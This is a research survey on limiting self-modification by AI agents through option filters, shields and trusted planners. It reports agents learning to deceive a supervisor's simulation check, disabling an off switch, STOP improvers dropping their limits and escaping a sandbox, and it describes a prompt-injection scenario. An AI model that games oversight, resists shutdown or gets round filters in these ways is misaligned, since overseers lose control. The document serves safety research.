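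If tests replace proofs, the main question is how good the approval step is. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models this step as a gate, a function V(p, q) that equals 1 if it approves replacing program p with program q. The gate could be a set of tests or a trained model that scores candidates, but it must always return an answer. The paper constructs hostile candidates using Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that programs can use their own full description. The simplest candidate runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if approved and well if rejected, so the gate's answer about it is always wrong.

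## Whether a filter can recognise options that lead to self-modification

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent's policy changes only when the agent names a new one, so a filter only has to check the name. The laboratory agent's code, memory and filter, however, are files on machines that other programs and people can reach. To protect the agent, a filter has to identify which ordinary actions will end up changing it.

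### An agent that its environment computes

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent embedded when it is part of its environment. Because the agent is smaller than its environment, it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. The same limit applies to its filter, which runs on the same machines as the agent. They also argue that, to an embedded agent, its future self is just another part of the environment.

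*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) formalises the embedded agent in two steps. The first step moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent proposes its next policy, and the environment then produces the policy that runs. Even if a filter made the agent propose its current policy every time, the environment could still replace that policy. In the laboratory, the agent might propose at midnight to carry on unchanged, and the maintenance program might install different code at 2 a.m.

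In the second step, the environment also does the agent's computing. The value of a history becomes

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over the agent's possible next states πₜ. ρ is the probability that the environment produces a given state, u is the utility, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula has no separate term for an action, so it has no list of options for a filter to shorten. Any filter the designers install is part of the first policy, π₁, and the environment can alter it from the next step on.

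Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells, and it receives a utility of 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Patterns drifting in from outside can destroy the heart, and the agent may drift away from its original cells. A rule forbidding this agent to change itself would first have to define which cells are the agent. Orseau and Ring also note that an embedded agent affects its environment whenever it computes anything. A filter that rejected every effect on the agent's own machine would therefore stop the agent from thinking.

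The belief component is just as vulnerable. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) consider agents whose memory the environment can rewrite, and show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

These models describe the most general case, but on real computers, file permissions keep most programs out of most files. Orseau and Ring themselves credit our "protective skulls" with helping intelligent agents to last. A boundary around an agent is therefore possible, but engineers have to build and maintain it.

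### Labels and effects

A filter can judge an option by its label, such as a tool's name or a file's address, or by its effects, which the filter has to predict. The laboratory's approved list uses labels.

Labels are more informative when each tool does only one thing. *Tether* (2026), which describes software for enforcing rules on AI agents, gives a rule against uploading any file the agent has copied from a list of servers and not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the software can track a file as it is copied under new names. If the agent has a general tool that runs any typed command, the software receives only a string of text. The rule for that case approximates the intention, because a command can print one file's contents into another without using the word "copy".

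Two options that are harmless separately may also have a harmful effect together. The laboratory agent could write a file and later schedule a job that runs it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that checks the order of tool calls against formal rules while the language model is still writing the next call. A rule against scheduling any file the agent wrote would catch this pair, but it would not apply if a member of staff ran the file. *MENTOR* (2026) compares such systems by whether they check the order of calls and the values passed to each tool, and by whether fixed rules or another language model makes the decision.

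*SiLR* (2026) filters a language model's commands by their effects. It tries each command in a simulation before executing it, and compares the safety violations before and after the command. It simulates one step ahead. In the laboratory, this would show only a new text file in the shared folder, because the maintenance program installs the file hours later. To detect the installation, the simulation would have to include the maintenance program and run until the next morning.

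### What Rice's theorem rules out

No filter can determine from a job's code, for every job, whether running it will ever overwrite the agent's decision code. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose engineers had a perfect test for jobs that overwrite the decision code. They could take any program P and write a job that runs P in a sealed simulation and then overwrites the decision code. This job overwrites the code exactly when P finishes, so the test would also determine whether P finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do.

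The theorem rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, but engineers could still build a cautious test that rejects every dangerous job along with some harmless ones. For example, they could accept only jobs written in a language that has no instruction for writing outside the job's own folder. This test would reject many harmless jobs in other languages, but no accepted job could overwrite the decision code as long as the software running the language worked correctly.

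The hostile program in *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows the same difference. A gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the program, but rejecting it only excludes a harmless program.

Engineers can also answer the easier question of whether a job overwrites the code within an hour by running it for that long on an isolated copy of the system. Or, instead of predicting what a job will do, they can have the operating system refuse any write to a protected file when a program attempts it. Rice's theorem doesn't affect this check because it concerns only one instruction at a time.

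Rice's theorem is therefore a weak objection to option filters. A more serious objection is that many routes to self-modification depend on things that no analysis of the code covers. For example, whether a technician will act on an email from the agent depends on their workload, mood and opinion of the agent, and the filter has no complete record of these.

### Forbidden and permitted lists

A list of forbidden options lets everything else through, including options that its authors never thought of. A list of permitted options blocks whatever its authors didn't think of, so it works as a cautious test. How much protection either gives depends on how narrow its entries are:

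| Laboratory filter | Routes still open | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid replacing the decision code | Files, emails and jobs that lead to new code | Repairs to the decision code |
| Forbid program files in the shared folder as well | Emails, jobs and programs stored as text | Scripts that the agent writes for staff |
| Permit scheduling, writing files and email | The same as in the first row | Repairs, and any useful option of another kind |
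| Permit only reordering the jobs that staff submit | Whatever those jobs or their order can bring about | User guides, emails and new jobs |

The broad permitted list in the third row leaves the same routes open as the short forbidden list in the first, and the agent loses more value under it. The narrow permitted list closes most of those routes. On an ordinary day the agent loses no value under the narrow list, because the night schedule, worth 8.00, is still available.

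The filter lowers performance on unusual days. Suppose that on one day in twenty, a fault in the queue requires a script that the agent isn't allowed to write, and only 30% of jobs finish on time. The average share of jobs finished on time falls from 0.80 to 0.775, which lowers the score from 8.00 to 7.75. A director might gladly accept this loss. But staff notice the bad days and not the changes that the filter prevented, so they have a reason to keep adding entries to the list.

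### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose the reasoning component proposes 10,000 options, and 100 of them lead to self-modification. The filter rejects 99 of those 100 and no others, so it classifies 99.99% of the options correctly. If the agent chose at random from the 9,901 options left, it would pick the one the filter missed about 0.01% of the time. But the decision component picks the option with the highest score, so if the missed option scores highest, the agent picks it every time.

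In the laboratory, there is reason to expect a high score. Replacing the decision code was worth 9.05 and the best harmless option 8.00, so other ways of getting the same code may also beat the schedule. Suppose all 100 dangerous options outscore all the harmless ones, and the filter misses each of them independently with a probability of 1%. The agent then modifies itself whenever the filter misses even one, which has a probability of

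1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To reduce this to 1%, the filter could miss only about one dangerous option in 10,000. This calculation may still be too favourable to the filter, because it assumes that its errors are independent. A reasoning component that searches for high-scoring options that pass the filter will tend to find the filter's mistakes, even if nobody designed it to.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one, but someone who selects as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad ones. They describe a rule called quantilization, under which an agent picks at random from the best few per cent of its options. With the best 1% of the 9,901 options, or 99 of them, the agent would pick the dangerous one about 1% of the time instead of every time. But if the same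 gap stayed open for 1,000 days, the agent would almost certainly pick it at least once. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent has no special reason to preserve its rule when it improves itself or builds a successor.

Accidents call for a different calculation. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of changing the agent by mistake, for instance because a badly written job overwrites a settings file. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such change is

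1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A filter that blocked 99% of these accidents would reduce the risk to 0.001% a step, and to about 1% over all 1,000 steps. The same catch rate may be almost worthless against an agent that selects the best option left, because a search for high scores, unlike accidents, can concentrate on the options that the filter misses. A test on randomly chosen options measures only the protection against accidents. To measure the protection against such an agent, engineers would have to run a strong search for high-scoring options that pass the filter, and then examine the best ones.

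### How a shield works

The best-developed option filters come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a shield, which keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions during and after training. In one version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which makes it an option filter. In the other, the agent chooses first and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

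To build a shield, designers supply a rule about what must never happen and a simplified model of what the environment can do after each action. A program combines them into a game between the agent and the environment. It works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the environment could force a violation. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states, called the winning region, whatever the environment does next.

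One of the examples is a tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres may come in before it can close the valve, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This rule accounts for what could happen three seconds later, which a list of approved valve settings could not do. Even for this small problem, the game has 602 states.

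Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and blocks no action unnecessarily, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game, any state where the environment departs from the model counts as a win for the agent. If a pipe bursts and water comes in at 5 litres a second, the shield's guarantee no longer applies.

The researchers tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the video game *Seaquest* and a simulation of the tank. In the driving test, the agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance. In the tank simulation, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. Each shield for the grid worlds and the driving simulation took two seconds or less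 to compute. These are good results on small simulated problems whose rules they could write down.

When the shield corrects choices after the agent has made them, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### Shielding an agent from changes to itself

To use this method against self-modification, engineers would make "the decision code has changed" a forbidden state and model the laboratory around the agent. If the model allows a technician to install new code after any email, the shield blocks every email. If it realistically allows a technician to install new code at any time, the environment can always force a violation, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

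The engineers would have to forbid only the changes the agent causes, but the game records which events happen, not what caused them. They could forbid emails that mention the decision code. That shield would work, but it would again rely on labels.

A shield can also block too much. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the original kind blocks any action that has even a tiny chance of leading to a bad state. One of their tests uses a corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that only maximised reward fell into the pit 12.5% of the time. The original kind of shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. A new shield with a 10% risk limit allowed about 20%.

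If designers accept some risk, a shield can't both keep the agent within that limit and leave alone every policy that meets it. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the limit is a 50% risk of disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action in either room but not both is within the limit. A policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield acts after the toss, so to rule out the second kind of policy it has to forbid the disastrous action in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that was within the limit. Some earlier shields that tolerate risk give no guarantee. In a power-management test with a limit of 1%, Heck and colleagues found that one of these shields allowed everything, and the agent reached a bad state 47.9% of the time.

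### When the model is missing or wrong

The shields described so far need a model of the environment, and designers seldom have an accurate one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that produces the model automatically, but it does so by converting the source code of simulated grid worlds. This method would not work for a physical environment such as a laboratory with staff, which has no source code.

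In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of estimating the model from samples, using variants of three problems, including a version of *Pac-Man*. Shields that used the single most likely value for each probability often fell short of the required level of safety when there were few samples. Shields that allowed for a range of values met it, but the agent earned less reward until samples became plentiful. With too few samples, the researchers sometimes couldn't construct this second kind of shield. They tested safety over only 15 episodes at a time, averaged over three training runs, so their proofs are stronger evidence than the measured rates.

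Their method also cannot prove that an event is impossible, however many samples it uses. Suppose the laboratory agent has written 1,000 files to the shared folder and none has changed its code. At 95% confidence, the interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use still allows a chance of up to about 0.37% that any given file will change it. The usual workaround is to assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. This is reasonable for a slippery floor, but harder to defend for a file that has an effect only if it contains exactly the right program.

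Other researchers replace the model with a critic, a trained program that estimates how safe an action is. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on its critic's accuracy, and the theory covers only environments without chance events. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a critic to judge whole sequences of actions, and report considerably safer training on simulated navigation tasks with no loss of performance. Judging sequences would help with the file that becomes active overnight. But an agent that picks the highest-scoring option that passes the filter can exploit the critic's errors.

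Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, report that their shield coped with differences between simulation and reality without further training, though the evidence again comes from grid worlds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes correcting the model during use. However, changing a shield can itself create a safety gap. Heck and colleagues' shield learns from the agent's choices and updates between episodes. They prove that updating it after every step could let an unsafe policy through, even though each version of the shield was safe.

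### Trusting a successor

A less restrictive filter would let through the rewrites and successors it could show to be safe. Suppose the laboratory agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions in advance, because they will depend on situations that haven't arisen. Instead, it has to prove that any action the successor proves to be safe is safe. If □P means "P is provable", the agent has to prove □P → P for every statement P of the form "this action is safe".

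Löb's theorem, which also explains how the agent reasoned itself into turning down the $10, makes this assurance useless. It states that if such a system of axioms can prove □P → P, it can prove P. Let P be "deleting all job records is safe". An agent that could prove "if there is a proof that the deletion is safe, then it is safe" could also prove that the deletion is safe, even if it is not. An agent that trusted all its own safety proofs this way could prove every action safe.

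Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid it by trusting only successors that reason from weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how an agent could trust its future selves without this decline. The problem is known as tiling agents because a successful design could repeat itself like a tile.

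Trusting successors without a reason can lead to a different failure, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) builds on Orseau and Ring's embedded agent and shows how faulty reasoning about future versions can cause this. The laboratory agent might skip today's backup because it trusts tomorrow's version to make one, and tomorrow's version might reason the same way.

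According to Demski and Garrabrant, the positive results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any option above a fixed threshold. Performance tests avoid the obstacle, but they only estimate how safe a successor is. An agent that compares many possible successors may select one whose estimate is too high.

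## Experiments with agents that could change themselves or had their options limited

Researchers have tested parts of this problem in small simulated worlds and in programs that rewrite their own code. Experiments from before 2025 used systems that are now well out of date, but some isolate a mechanism more clearly than later work does.

### A drink that changes the agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) introduced a set of small worlds for testing learning agents. In one, called whisky and gold, the agent must cross a room to reach a gold coin. The coin is worth 50 points and ends the episode, and the agent loses 1 point per step. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that are random, to 90%.

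The agent can only move up, down, left or right. None of these moves directly modifies the agent, so a filter that stopped it from setting its own exploration rate would allow all four. The task is therefore a small test of the broad claim that limiting an agent's options prevents self-modification. Leike and colleagues note that theorists had mostly studied agents that modify themselves directly and can predict the result, whereas this agent has to learn what whisky does by drinking it.

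They trained a learning program called Rainbow with two different rules. Both rules estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new situation s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

If the straight route through the flask takes four steps and the detour takes six, the detour is worth 50 − 6 = 44 without discounting. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, so it values the straight route at 50 + 5 − 4 = 51, as if the whisky did not affect those steps. Sarsa uses the steps the agent actually takes, which are mostly random after the whisky, so its estimate of the value of drinking falls.

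After a million training steps, the Q-learning version drank the whisky and the Sarsa version went round it. The researchers ran each program 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe training that went fairly well. The contrast also depended on using only the next reward in Q-learning's target. When the target included the next three rewards, Q-learning quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so the researchers switched that feature off.

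The Q-learning agent changed itself by accident. It drank the whisky because its estimates left out the change that drinking would cause, much like the ignorant agent in Everitt and colleagues' model. This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent without an explicit option to modify itself will stay as it is. The designers put the flask in the agent's path, so the result isn't evidence of how often such accidents happen. A designer who knew what the whisky did could also have blocked that one square.

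### Language models in the same room

Two experiments from 2026 put language models in the same world. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a written description of the room that listed the flask as an "item" worth 5 points and left out its effect. Each model planned all its moves in advance, so it couldn't react along the way. With fixed instructions, both models took the item in every episode of the final round and averaged about 1 point, compared with 44 for the detour.

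Gallego then let each model review three attempts and write rules for the next three. Both models started taking the detour after one review, even when they saw only their scores. Each condition had only three runs, though the results agreed almost perfectly across runs.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, and only the written rules carried over from one round to the next. The agents therefore learned to avoid the whisky through emulation, by following instructions they had written for themselves. If a designer had banned such instructions to prevent self-modification, both models would have kept drinking the whisky.

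The same kind of review could also make an agent worse. In a boat race around a track, both models sailed the right way under fixed instructions. After reviews based only on scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sailed the wrong way in most runs. The visible reward also fell, from 10 points to −5, so the model seems more likely to have kept following a bad rule than to have learned to exploit the reward, which is Gallego's explanation.

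Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on whisky and gold in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* and called the task "near-solved". Average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9. An agent that avoids the whisky earns at most 44 in Gallego's version, so if the two layouts match, models that averaged more than 44 sometimes drank it. An agent that moved mostly at random after drinking would struggle to reach GPT-5-mini's average of 47.9. Drinking may therefore have done little harm in Çağatan and Zhao's version, in which case the scores don't measure whether a model avoids damaging itself.

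In another of their tests, set in a world with an off switch, one version of the model Qwen3 got a nearly perfect safety score because it never tried to avoid being switched off. This result is a reason to look beyond scores, because the model's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that switches it off for an object to collect.

### When something overrides the agent's choice

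Whisky, an option filter, a supervisor who steps in, and a broken motor all change which action an agent carries out after it has chosen one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) treats these as one problem. In its model, an agent has a policy π, and P(a | π, s) is the probability that the agent actually carries out action a in situation s. For a filter, P follows the same formula as in the Auton framework.

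The researchers were interested in how an agent behaves if it learns while the override is in place. Q-learning converges on the best policy for a world without the override, so the agent neither avoids the override nor allows for it. Sarsa can ignore the override or account for it, depending on which next action its learning target uses. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy would have picked, so it ignores the override as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action the agent carried out, so it accounts for overrides at later steps, though not at the present one.

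Other methods score a whole policy by the total reward it collects. Evolution strategies, for example, try random variations of a policy and move towards those that score well. These methods fully account for the override's effect on reward, including the effect of any way of getting round it.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in a world with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can do either properly or exploit a flaw in its scoring. In simulation, proper work earns 0 and exploiting earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the task it didn't choose, so its average reward follows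 from its policy:

| Method | Chosen task | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, gets stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, gets stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Proper work throughout, for comparison | Real | Works properly | Works properly | 1.8 |

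Each method produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found the policy that passes the check and then exploits the flaw where doing so earns the most reward. Nobody had given the agent a goal of deceiving anyone. Langlois and Everitt say that the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the best to have, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious to the supervisor.

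The four methods also behaved differently with the off switch and with the whisky, which was tested in a smaller version of the room. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Leike and colleagues had attributed the original whisky result to whether an agent learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa learns about the policy it is following and still drank, so that explanation fails. The behavior depends instead on whether the learning rule takes account of the override.

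An agent that takes account of overrides will protect itself against both damage and supervision. Designers can distinguish between the two by choosing which action to record. If they record the action the agent picked before the whisky scrambled it, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the flask, while still ignoring the off switch. But designers have to know in advance which changes count as damage and which as supervision. The method also works only for overrides that depend on the policy's choice in the present situation, so it wouldn't cover a supervisor who decides whether to intervene by checking what the policy would do in other situations.

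The narrow claim about option filters holds only if the filter keeps catching what it should, and these results bear on that condition. An agent trained for total reward with a filter in place has an incentive to find options the filter misses. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions. An agent trained by Q-learning has no such incentive, but it still prefers the blocked option and will take it if the filter fails.

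The proofs and experiments cover agents small enough to store a separate value for each action in each situation. Training for language models often compares whole attempts by their total reward, which is closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models this way in a world where taking a shortcut loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. Their largest model reached about 40 points on the visible score and about 25 on a hidden score that always applied the penalty. These scores are consistent with Langlois and Everitt's result, although nothing overrode the model's actions and the training run had not finished.

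### Checking what an agent learns

Designers can limit which experiences an agent learns from instead of limiting its options. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an agent similar to Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which judges every change by its current utility function. The new agent treats each new experience as a possible modification of itself.

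When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent predicted, the agent makes two copies of its networks. It trains one on old experience alone and the other on both old and new experience. It then scores the policies of both copies with its current estimates of reward and value, which it freezes during the comparison. If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience and starts a new episode.

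In one test, the agent's job was to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gave it 5 points each time it pressed the cell, and pressing repeatedly moved the box down. An ordinary learner kept pressing. The careful agent predicted that learning from the 5 points would lead it to push the box down, which it rated badly by its current estimates, so it did not learn from them. When the researchers changed the layout so that the agent could collect the points without harming the main task, it learned from every experience.

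Opryshko and colleagues ran ten training runs on each of four grid worlds and three simulated robots. By the end, their agent performed about as well as one trained on the true goal, while ordinary learners exploited the faults. They also prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never off by more than ε, learning from an accepted experience can lower true performance by at most 2ε, because the two scores may each be wrong by ε, in opposite directions. This limit applies to one experience at a time, so small losses might still add up.

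The method needs early experience in which the agent has not yet exploited anything. Random movement provided this for the robots. For the grid worlds, the researchers built a version of each without the fault, which they could do only because they knew what the fault was. In the grid world where the agent can put a bucket over its head so that every tomato plant looks watered, they also supplied a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort.

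This experiment is evidence for the alternative that Everitt and colleagues preferred, an agent that can make a harmful change but chooses not to. It doesn't test restricting the agent's options, since the agent could press the faulty cell at any time.

### A program that improves its own improver

Language models made self-rewriting programs practical, because a model can write code that calls the same model in a better way. The code around a model, which decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers, is its scaffolding. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, let GPT-4 rewrite a piece of scaffolding called an improver. The improver takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for better versions, and returns the best one. An improver is also a program, so it can be its own input:

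Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the average score of an improver's solutions to a set of practice tasks. Only the improver's code could change, while GPT-4's weights, the scoring and the number of rounds were fixed.

The practice task was to work out a hidden rule from strings of bits with some wrong labels. Over five runs, average performance on new examples rose during the first three rounds. GPT-4 proposed search methods that the first improver didn't contain, such as keeping several candidates alive at once or recombining parts of good ones. Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers and tried it on five tasks it had not practised:

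| Task | First improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network into two parts | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden rule without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The same model did far better on some problems after rewriting the code that called it, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure lowered performance from round to round. An agent that edits itself needs to be good at editing, and scoring on practice tasks did not prevent bad changes by the weaker models.

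The experiment also shows why a limit should be kept outside the code an agent can edit. The researchers first wrote the limits on running time and model calls into the improver's instructions. Later versions of the improver dropped these limits, so the researchers moved them into the scoring. They also report that some of the generated code got past the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. None of this contradicts the narrow claim, because the improver was allowed to rewrite itself, but it is relevant to the claim's requirement that a filter stay in place.

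### The Darwin Gödel Machine and related systems

In 2025 the same idea reached ordinary software work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires before each rewrite with a test of how well the new version performs. Their system starts from one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round goes as follows:

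1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

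The agent could change any of its own code, but the language models and the rules for running the archive and picking parents stayed fixed. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The additions included better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing the agent's own proposed solutions.

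Luck probably explains little of this. If all 80 new agents were no better than the first and each attempted 200 problems, the luckiest would score about 27%, far short of 50%. Zhang and colleagues say that SWE-bench was probably in the models' training data, but the first and last agents ran on the same model, so memorised answers alone can't explain the difference between them. The new features also helped with other models and programming languages.

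Two comparison runs each removed one part of the method. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and the agents it produced made none. In the other, each new agent built on the latest version, without an archive. Both runs did worse than the full system. The first is close to an agent that may build successors but may not modify itself. Letting the successors do the building worked better, which suggests that the agents had become better at making improvements.

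A rule against changing weights would have allowed all of this. A rule against overwriting one's own files might have allowed it too, because each parent stayed in the archive unchanged while its edited copy went on to the benchmark. To keep the first agent's behaviour, designers would have had to stop it from copying and editing its code, which would have meant losing roughly 30 percentage points on SWE-bench. Unlike the invented loss in the laboratory example, this loss of useful work was measured, at least for an agent that starts out as simple as this one.

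The researchers instructed the agents to improve themselves, so the result can't show whether an agent with a different task would choose to modify itself. It does show that self-modification can be valuable enough that an agent that compares options by their results might choose it.

Other systems vary this method or let the agent change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) says that *Huxley-Gödel Machine* scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform, since a strong agent may have weak descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, so there is no separate stage for testing the new version before it acts. Gödel Agent (2024), which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine, alters parts of its own program as it runs. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents also share experience with each other.

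According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which brought gains in several fields. Zhang and colleagues had not let their agents edit the archive or the choice of parents, and left that for future work. As agents become able to edit more of the process, designers have fewer places to put restrictions that the agents can't remove.

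The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps the version that scores best. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps weaker agents, but picks high scorers more often as parents. Both are therefore close to evolution strategies in Langlois and Everitt's scheme. If a limit lowers the score, selection favours versions that get round it, whether or not any model tries to. The limits that disappeared in the Self-Taught Optimizer fit that pattern, though one case is weak evidence of a tendency.

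### A planner that never reads untrusted text

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) comes closer to a split agent with restricted options. It defends against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. One language model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't call tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

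Suppose a staff member asks the laboratory agent to send the overnight report to the address in a shared file, and an outsider has added an instruction to the file to replace the decision code. The planning model never reads the file, so the plan still has two steps, finding the address and sending the report. The instruction may influence the reading model, but that model can only return a value for the address. If the outsider has also changed the address, the interpreter has a record that it came from the file, and a rule can forbid sending reports to addresses from that source.

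On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks and attacks for testing such agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed tasks at a rate comparable to an unprotected agent's. This is useful evidence for the narrow claim that software outside a language model can limit what the model does without making it useless, as shields had already done for much simpler agents.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the approach leaves the model unchanged, so companies can use it with models they can't retrain. The paper also identifies a weakness in how CaMeL writes its plans, which are programs in a restricted form of Python. Python lets a running program inspect and alter its own parts, and features like this make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

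The evidence for the broad claim is much weaker, because CaMeL was designed to guard against outsiders. Its design relies on trusting the planning model, which both reasons and decides. If that model planned to email a technician and ask for new decision code, no untrusted data would be involved, and the interpreter would stop the email only if someone had written a rule against it. CaMeL does block one route to emulation, since text from outside can't become a new plan for the agent to follow. But it doesn't stop an agent from writing instructions for itself, and such instructions changed the behaviour of Gallego's agents after a single review.

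### A test of the full proposal

None of these experiments tests the full three-part proposal. The grid-world agents had no filter between a reasoning component and a decision component, the self-rewriting programs were allowed to rewrite themselves, and CaMeL was tested against attackers rather than a planner that could benefit from new code.

To test this directly, researchers could give an agent ordinary work on isolated machines, much as in the laboratory example, and leave open several indirect routes to self-modification, such as a maintenance program that installs files from a shared folder. They would compare four versions of the agent, with and without separate components and with and without an option filter, and count how many runs ended with the agent changed or replaced. They would also need to vary how much the agent stood to gain from new code, because an agent with nothing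 to gain might leave the routes alone even without a filter.

Such a test would need many runs. If no agent changed itself in 300 runs, the researchers could be 95% confident only that this happens in fewer than about 1% of runs, which would still be a high rate for an agent that works every day.

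## What deployed AI agents have shown

Companies already let agents write files, start programs and send messages on machines used for real work. The laboratory agent had the same kinds of options. Documents from 2026 describe what such agents are allowed to change and what happened when some got past their limits, although the agents' developers didn't set them up to test the three-part proposal.

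### What a working agent can change

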